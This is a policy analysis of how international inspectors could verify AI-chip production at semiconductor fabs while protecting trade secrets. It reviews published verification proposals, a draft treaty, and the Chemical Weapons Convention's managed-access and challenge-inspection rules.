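# Managed access in semiconductor fabs: inspecting AI chip production without revealing process secrets

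## What inspectors would need to confirm in a chip fab, and what the fab would want to keep secret

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Only a few fabs make the processors that companies use to train and run large AI systems. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. The notes also estimate that only two or three plants support the manufacturing generation used for most AI chips. People who want international limits on AI often focus on these fabs because there are so few to watch, but their owners guard them closely.

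No AI agreement that provides for fab inspections is in force, but the proposals give a fair idea of what inspectors would need to confirm. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections to check that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips, or makes only authorised designs. It separately lists checking that new chips carry governance hardware built to specification. Inspectors would therefore need to find out whether each chip has the features the agreement requires and how many chips the fab made.

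A governance feature is any part of a chip that an agreement requires, and the candidates vary widely in physical form. One candidate is an identity key, which is a number fused onto the chip. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, puts such a key on its Hopper and Blackwell processors, and a protected circuit on the same piece of silicon verifies it, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that use such a key to prove their location remotely, and notes that the main weakness is that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

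Another candidate is extra circuitry. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes adding logic that would cap such counts at a level set by a licence. The most elaborate candidate is a separate device, such as the "guarantee processor" described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, and an attempt to open the enclosure wipes the secret keys. The number, the circuitry and the enclosed device are added at different stages of production, so where inspectors need to be depends on which of them the agreement requires.

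### From layout to finished chip

Chip production starts with the layout, the geometric plan of every layer of the chip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that a design firm draws it on a computer, using a process design kit specific to the fab that supplies it. Software can search the layout file, so an inspector with the file, or the right part of it, could check that the agreed usage limiter is there and that its wiring matches a reference. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if nobody trusts the designer, someone also has to check that the declared design contains no backdoor, which is harder.

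The layout then goes onto photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer. Hitachi High-Tech's *Semiconductor manufacturing process*, a toolmaker's introduction, describes the basic cycle, in which machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive material called photoresist, and project the pattern onto it. Masks are worth logging because they are physical objects specific to one design, and a fab cannot print the chip without the right set. Every die (the rectangle of silicon that will become one chip) gets the same pattern from the same mask, so an inspector who has checked the masks can expect the usage limiter on every die printed with them. Checking the masks does not confirm the identity key, because the key has to differ from chip to chip and the maker normally writes it in electrically later.

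Wafer processing repeats the cycle for each layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to the toolmaker ASML, which Baker and colleagues quote. Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, told a congressional subcommittee in 2026 that even less complex chips involve hundreds of process steps. A process recipe is the group of settings that one machine uses for one step, such as gas flows, temperatures, times and doses. The process flow is the ordered list of all the steps. During processing, the fab also measures its wafers and looks for defects. *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the instrument supplier MKS, marks the steps where this happens.

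A visitor to the production line could count the wafers going in, which the industry calls wafer starts. An expert who saw a half-finished wafer might tell from the size of its repeating rectangles that it carries large processors rather than phone chips. The transistors are far too small to see, so inspectors would learn less about the governance features on the production line than anywhere else, even though it is where they would come closest to the fab's secrets.

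Wafer test is the first point at which each chip, or die, can be tested electronically. A probe checks every die, and the fab marks the failures for removal, as Orbray, a Japanese components maker, describes. The share of dies that work is the yield. Blades or lasers then cut the wafer into separate dies (dicing), which makes the chips harder to track because one wafer becomes dozens of small objects, some of which will be scrapped. A fab that wanted to hide chips could write off good dies as bad. Makers also sell partly defective dies with the bad sections switched off, so they have some discretion over which dies count as failed.

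Packaging mounts the die on a base and adds its external electrical connections. For an AI chip, this stage also places stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the logic die. *If Anyone Builds It* treats a large amount of this memory as one of the features inspectors could use to tell AI chips from other chips made with the same processes, but the feature is absent until packaging. Packaging may also happen at a different site. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) notes that many plants specialise in particular stages and that companies often ship unfinished chips across borders between them. Some packages hold more than one logic die (Nvidia's Blackwell has two), so an agreement would have to specify whether it counts dies or packages.

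The last stage is the final test, in which the maker confirms that the unit works. In TechTarget's outline of the process, the chip is then ready for sale. Inspectors can do the most at this stage. They can count units, read serial numbers and keys, and run the usage limiter to check that it activates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes sending guarantee processors to randomly chosen testing facilities, where testers would image them in detail and compare them with the design. According to the paper, if testers examine about one device in a thousand and a cheat slips in 1,000 doctored devices, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one of them.

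Inspectors can check chips' features by sampling, because one bad chip is enough to prove a violation. Sampling can't confirm how many chips the fab made, since inspectors could pass a thousand chips at the final test without learning that another thousand had left the building as bare dies the week before. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) therefore calls for tracking every AI chip in scope from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. For outsiders to trust the total, inspectors need a count from early in production, most naturally wafer starts, and a record of what happened to each die afterwards. Collecting this information brings them closer to the part of the fab that its owner least wants them to see.

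### What inspectors need and what they can do without

| Group | Information | Use to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the compliance questions | Layout blocks that hold governance features; identity numbers; units shipped | Direct evidence on features or on the count |
| Secret and irrelevant | Process recipes; process flow; defect data; names of materials suppliers | None, for either question |
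| Relevant and secret | Yield; wafer starts; customer names; full layouts that belong to outside design firms | Tests whether the declared figures and designs are true |

*Securing Fab Data* (2026), from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, lists sensitive fab data: design and layout files, process recipes and measurement parameters, equipment telemetry, engineering change records, yield models, and datasets that suppliers share. Much of this is irrelevant to an AI agreement. For example, inspectors don't need furnace temperatures to check whether a chip has a usage limiter. Fabs could protect data like this mostly by covering screens during an inspection, but not all fab secrets are so irrelevant to what inspectors need to confirm.

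A fab would want to keep its yield, the share of dies that work, secret, but inspectors need some information about it to check how many chips the fab made. Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers with room for 60 dies on each, and declares 36,000 chips. That declaration is accurate if the yield is 60%, but if the yield is 80%, the fab has made 48,000 chips and left 12,000 undeclared. Inspectors who know nothing about yield cannot tell these cases apart. If they have reliable counts of both wafers and chips, however, they can calculate the yield.

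Chipmakers' dealings with the US government, a far friendlier audience than a foreign inspectorate, offer some evidence of how strongly they would resist disclosing figures like these. During the 2021 chip shortage, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked companies for inventories, lead times, spare capacity, and each product's top three customers with their shares of sales. Answering was voluntary, and companies could mark their answers as confidential. TSMC still replied that it would not hand over "confidential client information", according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021). Caixin (2021) reported that TSMC eventually submitted a publicly available questionnaire and two restricted files of confidential business information.

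Two years later the government wanted more, this time in exchange for subsidies. *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023), from NIST, the US standards institute that ran the subsidy programme, told applicants to break down their revenue forecasts into capacity, utilisation, price and yield for each type of wafer. An inspector would need nearly the same figures for the calculation above. Tom's Hardware's *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable* reports that South Korean chipmakers objected that this threatened their trade secrets.

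US law protects such submissions from public release, as NIST explains in its guidance on applicants' data, but the government that collects the figures still sees them. Under an inspection agreement, the company would be worried about a foreign government seeing them. Chipmakers would probably resist that more than they resisted the Americans, though both episodes also suggest that they will bargain over the form of disclosure rather than simply refuse.

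### Whose secrets they are

The fab owns only some of the secrets inside it. Its own secrets are the process flow, most of the recipes, the yield and the number of wafer starts, and it wants to keep them from competing fabs.

The secrets of how the machines work belong to the toolmakers. Some machines have only one supplier, such as the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest layers, which only ASML makes. A toolmaker fears that someone will copy its machine, but has little reason to care whether the world learns how many chips the machine produced. Relations between fabs and toolmakers are already wary. SEMI singles out outside vendors as one of the highest-risk points of exposure, because they often need privileged access to maintain and calibrate equipment, and fabs often have limited visibility into what vendors do with that access.

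The customers, firms like Nvidia that design chips and pay a fab to make them, own the layouts, and they don't want rivals to learn the size of their orders. The fab sees a lot of this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* credits the leading manufacturers with "significant visibility into chip design". It holds the information on its customers' behalf, though, and has no business handing it over without asking them. (At a company that designs and makes its own chips, as Intel does, these two owners are one.)

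These interests favor different kinds of inspection. A fab would prefer that inspectors read layouts and serial numbers and stay off the production line, while its customers would rather they count wafers and not see the layouts. Toolmakers could accept either arrangement, provided that nobody lingers beside an open machine. An agreement negotiated by only the fab or only its government is likely to reveal someone else's secrets.

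Customer names are also weak evidence because the fab itself may not know who ends up with its chips. TSMC said in its annual report that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final users of its chips (Taipei Times, 2025). Months earlier, it had emerged that AI chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries. Inspectors who obtained the customer names would learn a commercial secret but might still not know where the chips went.

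### Managed access, and the fab of a rival state

Managed access lets inspectors verify compliance while the host hides whatever is irrelevant to it. The host may cover equipment or keep inspectors out of a room, but must then give them another way to confirm compliance. The best-known rules of this kind are in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Proposals for AI have begun to borrow the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that more sensitive sites could have more automated checks and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". The suggestion concerns sites that house AI chips, and a fab has more secrets to protect than most of those.

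The agreements that matter most would be between rivals, though the arrangement is easier to imagine between allies. Scher and Thiergart frame their whole analysis around how the United States and China could check on each other. What the host stands to lose then depends on which side is ahead in chipmaking. A fab in Taiwan or Arizona that admitted Chinese inspectors would be showing the leading technology to a country that wants it, and past theft cases give the fab reason for concern. American inspectors would learn less about making chips from a Chinese fab, but they would see how far China has progressed.

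Some of that is already public because outsiders buy Chinese products and take them apart. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. It found that SMIC was still packing circuits more densely but remained well behind its global peers in efficiency. A teardown won't reveal how many wafers SMIC starts or what share of its dies work, which are the figures Washington would most like to have. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) argue that SMIC's limited capacity holds back China's effort to replace Nvidia more immediately than any shortage of design skill. An honest count of AI chips from SMIC's fabs would measure that constraint directly. It would also answer one of the two compliance questions, so the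 fab could not keep it from inspectors by covering things inside the building. The parties could only negotiate over how exact the number is and who gets to see it.

Rivalry between chipmakers also makes it harder to interpret a host's refusal to grant access. A host protecting a real trade secret and a host hiding an undeclared production line would both ask to keep inspectors out of the same area, and would give the same reason. An inspector needs detailed knowledge of how fabs work to judge the request, but the people who know the most are engineers from competing chipmakers and their suppliers, whom the host would least want to admit.

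## What proposed AI agreements say about inspecting fabs

Researchers have published ways to verify AI agreements since at least 2023, and most of these include some monitoring of fabs. The researchers focus mostly on data centres, though, and typically give fabs a paragraph or a row in a table. They regard the small number of advanced fabs as an advantage for inspectors, but have written much less about what a fab would have to show an inspector.

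### Baker's list of measures

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives an unusually full list of measures for fabs. Baker studies how states check on each other's nuclear weapons and materials, and in an appendix works out how the same methods would apply to AI chips. Baker labels the result "not a policy suggestion". The aim was to show that inspectors could do the job mainly with methods that have a track record, and Baker doesn't consider showing this enough to justify a recommendation.

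The imagined treaty obliges states to report every cutting-edge AI chip, and every machine that makes them, to an international organisation. The chips must also have certain agreed features, including a unique identifier. A declared fab could cheat on the count by running its declared machines more than it admits, or by running machines that it never declared. (A state could also build a secret fab. Baker would look for those with satellites, suppliers' sales records and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.)

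To catch under-reporting, Baker would put instruments on the machines or their power systems to record how much the machines produce. Inspectors would also monitor the fab's procurement for undeclared purchases of materials and run permanent checks at the site's exits for undeclared chip shipments.

Inspectors would search the fab for undeclared machines. They would also compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms, a check that nuclear inspectors call design information verification. The procurement and exit checks would also help, because the fab has to obtain any machines and parts from somewhere and move them through the gate.

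Baker relies on sampling to check the features. Inspectors choose identifiers at random, the operator presents the matching chips, and the inspectors check them for tampering. They could do this at data centres, at storage sites, and at the fab soon after production.

Baker does not rate the measures by how much they would reveal. Going by what fabs normally keep secret, the exposure would probably look like this:

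| Measure | Violation it could catch | What inspectors would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments on machines or power systems | More production than declared | Wafer counts, perhaps the timing of steps |
| Procurement monitoring | Undeclared purchases of materials or machines | Quantities bought, suppliers' names |
| Portal monitoring | Undeclared shipments in or out | Shipment volumes |
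| Searches for undeclared machines | Hidden capacity | Number, type and position of machines |
| Checks of the building's layout | Secret rooms | The floor plan |
| Sampling of chips after production | Missing or altered features | The chip's design, if they open the chip |

In a footnote, Baker also considers inspecting the chip-making machines themselves to confirm that they are set up to build in the required features from the start. Baker warns that this could be much harder technically and more disruptive than inspecting chips, and could raise "stronger information security concerns". That is the appendix's only comment on chipmaking secrets. When Baker discusses secrecy at length, the worry is that inspections would expose the data and software of companies that use AI chips, and the proposed solution is to develop privacy-preserving ways of inspecting the chips. Those methods would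 not protect a fab's process flow from its competitors.

The footnote rightly directs inspectors to finished chips, but this only shows what features the chips have. To count them, the scheme relies heavily on the instruments. Baker lists these among measures that together seem capable of detecting, with at least 90% probability, any attempt to get large numbers of chips to undeclared places, but the appendix doesn't specify what the instruments would measure. They might monitor what goes into and comes out of the machines, which is the example given in a separate cost estimate. That estimate assumes inspectors can verify production levels without interrupting the fab, and Baker notes that costs could be much higher if they can't.

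Inspectors should at least be able to handle the number of visits. Baker found that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, carries out about 2,900 inspections a year.

### Proposals to send inspectors inside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler kind of fab visit. Inspectors would look for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, whose presence shows what generation of chips the site can make. They would then use the floor area or the number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips the site could produce. They could also examine a sample of chips, "potentially midway through production", to check whether they contain the required mechanisms. An agreement could add continuous monitoring.

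Counting lithography machines reveals relatively little, but it sets only a loose limit on output. In the earlier example, a fab declares 36,000 chips but makes 48,000. If inspectors know only that its lithography machines could have handled 1,500 wafers of 60 dies each, they can conclude that it made no more than 90,000 chips, which would not expose the false declaration. The same machines may also print phone chips, so the limit is not specific to AI chips. Counting machines would be more useful for showing that a fab could not have made advanced chips at all.

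A wafer sampled midway through production is a physical record of the process up to that point, and inspectors can't yet switch on its chips to test a usage limiter. Some buried circuits might be easier to image before later layers cover them, but a fab would have good reason to offer finished chips instead.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge the secrecy problem in their table of limitations, where they describe fab inspections as invasive and a threat to intellectual property. They add that inspectors may struggle to spot violations without highly specialised expertise. The table also lists, for each method, others that could make up for its weaknesses. For fab inspections it lists chip location tracking, which helps to follow chips after they leave the fab but does nothing to protect process secrets. Elsewhere they suggest limiting inspectors' access to preserve trade secrets. Their example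 is a data centre, where inspectors would learn that no unauthorised training run is under way without learning what the chips are doing. They don't work out how this would apply to a fab.

Scher and Thiergart describe a broader inspection, with human inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. The inspectors would check that the fab builds the agreed on-chip measures into its chips, has the capacity it claims, and isn't making or distributing chips without authorisation. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as "high" and estimate that this would take less than a year to design and implement.

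The "high" rating means only that they know of no major technological hurdles. All their ratings assume that political will worldwide would match that of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and that the work of thousands of people would be easy to arrange. They call these assumptions "very optimistic" and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly.

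A fab's wish to protect its process hardly affects the rating, because it is not a technological obstacle to letting inspectors in. With enough political will, a government could order a company to admit inspectors, and they would see just as much as if the company had invited them. The rating supports the narrower claim that nobody has to invent anything before a first visit can happen.

Their next entry, on checking chips for backdoors, does include a safeguard. International inspectors would evaluate a chip's design and test a few randomly chosen chips against it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each country send only a small group of experts, working under strong information security, so that the customers' layouts don't leak. The same precautions could presumably protect the fab's recipes and yields as well, but they propose them for the design check and not for the fab visit.

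Ansari's survey of governance mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". The category covers fabs, data centres and chip storage sites, but most of the evidence concerns data centres, storage sites or nuclear plants. According to the same entry, the researchers who defined the most demanding level of AI auditing, which includes short-notice site visits and destructive tests on hardware samples, consider it not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Inspectors could already visit a fab, but a rating for inspections in general doesn't establish whether they could catch a determined cheat there.

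### A draft agreement with an unwritten annex

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, contains treaty text, while the other proposals so far are lists of options. Article VI, on chip production, requires a new international body to coordinate monitoring of every facility that makes or might make AI chips, so that inspectors can follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. Monitoring starts with fabrication and also covers high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly.

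The draft leaves out how inspectors would do the monitoring. According to a bracketed note, an annex would have to describe the methods and define "AI chip" and "production facility". This is normal for an early draft, and arms control treaties do put such details in annexes. But a fab owner would look at the annex first, since it would settle who enters the building, what they may see and what they may write down. Article VI doesn't mention process secrets, though the drafters accept in their introduction that verification risks leaking sensitive information, and count this among the agreement's drawbacks.

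Under the article, production of AI chips must stop where tracking and monitoring is "not feasible or implemented", until the new body declares that acceptable measures are in place. This gives fabs a strong reason to cooperate, because a fab that refused access would lose its AI business. It could still dispute the form of access, but it could not make AI chips during the dispute.

Even if fabs stopped making AI chips, they would still need to be inspected. Ansari notes that satellite images and electricity data can show whether a fab has shut down. But a fab that stops making AI chips doesn't have to shut down, because it can use some of the same processes to make smartphone chips, and from outside it would look as busy as before. The drafters consider banning all new AI chips as a fallback, but concede that somebody would still have to monitor the fabs to make sure they were making only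 other chips.

The article also allows the agreement's governing council to cap the total number of AI chips made each year, so that no country can stockpile them and then withdraw. Under a cap, even chips that go to declared data centres have to be counted, and counting is the part of compliance that reveals wafer starts and yield.

The host will also care who does the counting. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, and the draft supports their separate efforts to verify compliance. Most of the fabs in question belong to TSMC. Taiwan would not need to sign, but the draft suggests that it could declare itself bound and open to routine or short-notice inspections, much as it already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States. Taiwan seems unlikely to accept Chinese engineers in TSMC's production areas on those terms,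 and China seems unlikely to accept a count that its own people had no part in.

A leak of process secrets would also undermine the agreement's purpose. Article VIII restricts research that advances AI chip fabrication, and the drafters say that monitoring is feasible largely because advanced chipmaking is complex and concentrated in few places. An inspector who learned TSMC's process flow could help another country build more fabs, each of which would also need monitoring. So even governments that care only about AI risk have a reason to protect the secrets.

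The commentary on Article VI raises the idea of designing facilities to be easier to inspect, which deserves more attention than it gets there. The IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities this way. A company planning a new fab could also design for inspection, for instance by routing all finished wafers through one room where inspectors can count them without seeing any machines. Changing an existing fab would be harder.

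### How many proposals include fab inspections

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals and finds fab inspections in three of them, by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues (2025). Harack and colleagues combine inspections with production tracking and a registry of chip locations. The comparison leaves out Baker's 2023 scheme. It includes the draft agreement but doesn't list fab inspections as part of it, perhaps because the agreement's methods are still unwritten.

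Six of the eight proposals include production tracking, but four of those six do not include fab inspections, according to the comparison. Those four may rely on the fab's own records or on counting chips further down the supply chain.

Three out of eight also doesn't measure expert opinion, because the field is small and its members read each other's drafts. Scher and Thiergart, for example, thank Harack, Baker and two of Wasil's co-authors for discussion or feedback.

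The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions". It treats chip tracking, with controls on transfers and a halt at any fab that can't be tracked, as technically sufficient to keep new chips under control. This seems plausible given how few fabs there are. But trade secrets are a commercial friction and the main reason a fab would resist tracking, so the conclusion is of little use to anyone trying to negotiate access.

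### Inside, at the boundary or by instrument

These proposals agree more than their lists suggest, since nearly all of them include a count of chips and some assurance about the chips' features. They differ mainly on whether inspectors go inside the fab, stay at its boundary, or rely on instruments. Wasil and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart would send inspectors inside, while Baker uses all three methods. The draft agreement leaves the choice open, although the closest precedent it cites is a boundary check at factories that had made missiles.

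A missile is much easier to stop at a gate than a shipment of chips. The drafters mention that inspectors there could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. For a cost estimate, Baker assumes that a serious violation takes at least 10,000 AI chips running for a year. If each wafer yields 36 working dies, that many chips come from about 280 wafers, which fit in a dozen of the 25-wafer boxes that fabs use. Such boxes regularly leave the site for legitimate reasons, because chips are often packaged elsewhere. Guards at the gate would have to check the contents of each box against production records from inside the fab.

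The draft agreement sets a far stricter limit, banning unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A single wafer of H100-class dies holds more than twice that many. The dies can't be used without packaging and memory, which may be the best argument for putting some of the checks further down the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Tracking the memory would make stolen dies much less useful, but inspectors would have to ask three more companies for access to their records.

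How strict the boundary must be therefore depends on how many missing chips the parties can tolerate. If they worry only about tens of thousands, sealed boxes and good records might be enough. If even a few dozen matter, inspectors also need reliable numbers from the production line.

Instruments could supply those numbers without putting a foreign engineer next to a machine, and unlike visiting inspectors, they would work around the clock. But the host would have to trust that the device records only what the parties agreed. A power meter precise enough to count wafers might also show how long each step takes, which is part of the recipe. The inspectors would have to trust that nobody has tampered with the device or routed wafers around it. The toolmaker also has an interest, since the device would be attached to its machine. Even an instrument that works perfectly reveals wafer starts to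 whoever reads it, so the parties would still have to decide who can read it.

If an agreement covers only chip features, inspectors can mostly stay out of fabs because they can check finished chips instead. For example, Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes checking that new chips did not come from banned research by studying their designs or the finished chips, with help from the manufacturers.

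On-site inspectors are hardest to replace when a discrepancy needs explaining. A meter can show that a machine processed more wafers than the fab declared, but not whether the extra wafers were test runs, scrap or hidden production. To find out, someone has to look at the wafers, read the logs or question the staff. Inspectors also have to walk through the fab to search for undeclared machines.

The most sensible arrangement is probably to rely on instruments and boundary checks day to day and to send inspectors in when those leave a question open. Baker's history gives some support for starting this way, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker recommends building an incomplete system early, with powers that let states close its gaps quickly later. But an early system that concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and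 states greatly strengthened it only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Secret fabs are less of a danger for now because, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today. The more immediate worry is hidden production at a declared fab, where a right to enter is most valuable. Even if inspectors seldom used that right, the fab would want to know in advance what it could cover up when they arrived.

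## The managed-access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into ordinary chemical companies to check that they aren't helping to make any. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Like fabs, chemical companies have processes and customers to protect, so the treaty has long, specific rules on what a host may hide. Article IX lets one state demand an inspection in another, the Verification Annex sets out the procedures, and the Confidentiality Annex governs what happens to the information.

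The rules let a host cover anything unrelated to chemical weapons. If a secret bears on compliance, the host has to let inspectors establish the facts and trust them to keep those facts confidential. Under similar rules, a fab could cover most of its recipes but could not simply withhold its yield and wafer starts.

### Routine inspections

Chemical plants declare what they make, and routine inspections check those declarations. The treaty lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons agents and related chemicals with almost no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. A further category covers plants that make other organic chemicals but could switch to more dangerous ones. The notice and time limits below come from the treaty text published by the OPCW and from *Your company and the Chemical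 Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide by UKNA, the British office that handles inspections.

| Type of plant | Minimum notice | Time limit | Facility agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before arrival in the country | None | Required |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | Required unless both sides agree to do without one |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | Only if the host state asks |
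| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | Only if the host state asks |

Outside Schedule 1, no site has to accept more than two routine inspections a year.

The convention applies its strictest checks to the least commercial facilities. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and makes most of what it needs at a single small facility where no reaction vessel holds more than 100 litres. The state gives the OPCW detailed diagrams and an equipment inventory for that facility, and inspectors monitor the facility through visits and on-site instruments. Large commercial plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals get five days' notice of a one-day inspection, and they declare their output only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

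The convention has no category for an AI chip fab under a production cap, which would combine the strictest kind of limit with the most commercially sensitive kind of plant. Declaring output in ranges would protect the fab's sales figures but make the cap unenforceable. The fab in the earlier example declared 36,000 chips and made 48,000, and both numbers would fall within a range of 10,000 to 100,000.

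#### The declared plant as the boundary

The convention distinguishes a plant site, which is the whole works, from a plant, which is one building or production area within it. Inspectors concentrate on the declared plant. At a Schedule 2 site, the facility agreement governs access to other areas, or the managed-access rules do if there is no agreement. At a Schedule 3 site, the inspectors and the host agree on the extent of that access. At sites in the category of other organic chemicals, the host may manage access even to the declared plant.

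Companies have some say in where a declared site's boundary runs. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the American counterpart to the British guide, allows the site to be smaller than the area inside the company's fence, but requires the company to explain the boundary. Under a similar rule, a chipmaker could declare its production building and leave out the research line next door. Inspectors would then need some assurance that wafers don't move between the two.

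The treaty's list of places inspectors may visit in a declared plant follows the material from where raw chemicals arrive, along the feed lines to the reaction vessels, and on to storage, waste handling and the area for batches that fail specification. It mentions only the "external aspect" of the vessels. This approach translates fairly well to a fab. Without opening a machine, inspectors could see where blank wafers arrive, the outsides of the machines, the boxes that move between them and where scrapped wafers end up.

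#### Records

The treaty entitles inspectors at Schedule 2 plants to see records, "as appropriate", to confirm that production matches the declaration and that nobody has diverted the chemical. At Schedule 3 plants they see records only where both sides agree that it would help. UKNA warns British companies that inspectors at either kind of plant will draw up a mass balance, in which the amounts produced and bought have to match the amounts used, sold, thrown away and lost. To do this, they go through production records, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts for the last three calendar years at a Schedule 2 site and the last one at a Schedule 3 site.

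A fab could do the same with dies. The fab in the earlier example would have 24,000 dies left to explain as scrap, test pieces or unfinished work. The inspector could ask for their test records or ask to see the scrap. The fab would have to disclose its wafer starts and rough yield, but chemical companies already give inspectors similar figures. That is the best precedent in the convention for asking fabs to disclose theirs.

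#### Facility agreements

A facility agreement settles the details for one site in advance. At a Schedule 2 site, the inspectors help draft it during their first visit, and the state and the OPCW should conclude it within 90 days. It follows a model text and sets how often inspectors may come and how they will work. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also requires it to specify which areas inspectors may enter, how they will take and analyse samples, which records they may see, what instruments they may use, and where on site they will store confidential papers.

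Fabs would probably find this part of the convention the most useful, because the arguments take place before inspectors reach the clean room, with lawyers and engineers present. The signatories are the state and the OPCW, though, so a fab would have to persuade its government to defend the interests of its toolmakers and customers as well as its own.

#### What inspectors may do on site

Under the general rules, the host does most of the hands-on work. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*, site staff normally take the samples and photographs that inspectors request. Inspectors may not operate the plant, but they can ask staff to run a particular operation while they watch. They can interview employees in the presence of a government representative, who may object to questions that seem irrelevant. If nobody can explain what an object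 or building is for, staff photograph it at the inspectors' request and the open question goes into the report.

Inspectors may bring their own equipment if it is on an approved list. The host can check it at the airport and exclude anything that doesn't match its description. The Indian CWC National Authority's manual for escort officers, *Chemical Industry Inspections*, says the host keeps excluded items under joint seal until the team leaves. Inspectors must also follow site rules that protect "controlled environments", which in a fab would include the clean rooms.

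### A challenge inspection, step by step

In a challenge inspection, the OPCW inspects a site at the request of a state that suspects another of cheating there. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a bulletin for American companies, notes that any facility can face one, declared or not. No state has yet requested one, according to UKNA, so the timetable has been tested only in exercises.

The treaty encourages states to ask questions before requesting an inspection, and the questioned state has ten days to answer. A state that remains suspicious can send a request to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The request names the site, the rule that the host may have broken and the grounds for suspicion. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires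 the votes of three-quarters of all council members, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. An AI agreement that gave the United States and China vetoes on its council, as the draft treaty described earlier does, would have to exempt challenge inspections from those vetoes to match this rule.

The following deadlines come from Part X of the Verification Annex, as reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. They run from when the inspectors land.

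| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The host state learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another; at most declared plants, the team is already at the perimeter |
| 36 hours after | The team is at the perimeter of any other site |
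| 108 hours after | The team has access inside the perimeter |

The perimeter is the line around the area that the team may inspect. The accusing state draws it at least ten metres outside any building, and it may not cut through an existing security fence. The host can propose a different line, but it must contain the whole requested area. If the two sides still disagree when the team reaches the site, they have another 72 hours to negotiate before the host's line becomes final. The host gains little except time, because it must still provide access within the original line.

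At a declared plant, the declared boundary normally serves as the inspection perimeter. Inspectors get access after a briefing and a discussion of the inspection plan, which together may take no more than three hours. They could therefore enter the plant 27 hours after landing. AI chip fabs would presumably all be declared, so this faster timetable would apply to them.

#### Watching the exits

Once at the perimeter, the team logs and films traffic at the exits. It can inspect departing vehicles, though the host may limit the team's view of a load if the host can show in some other way that the load is unrelated to the suspected violation. The team works in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the perimeter, where it may also take air, soil and waste-water samples.

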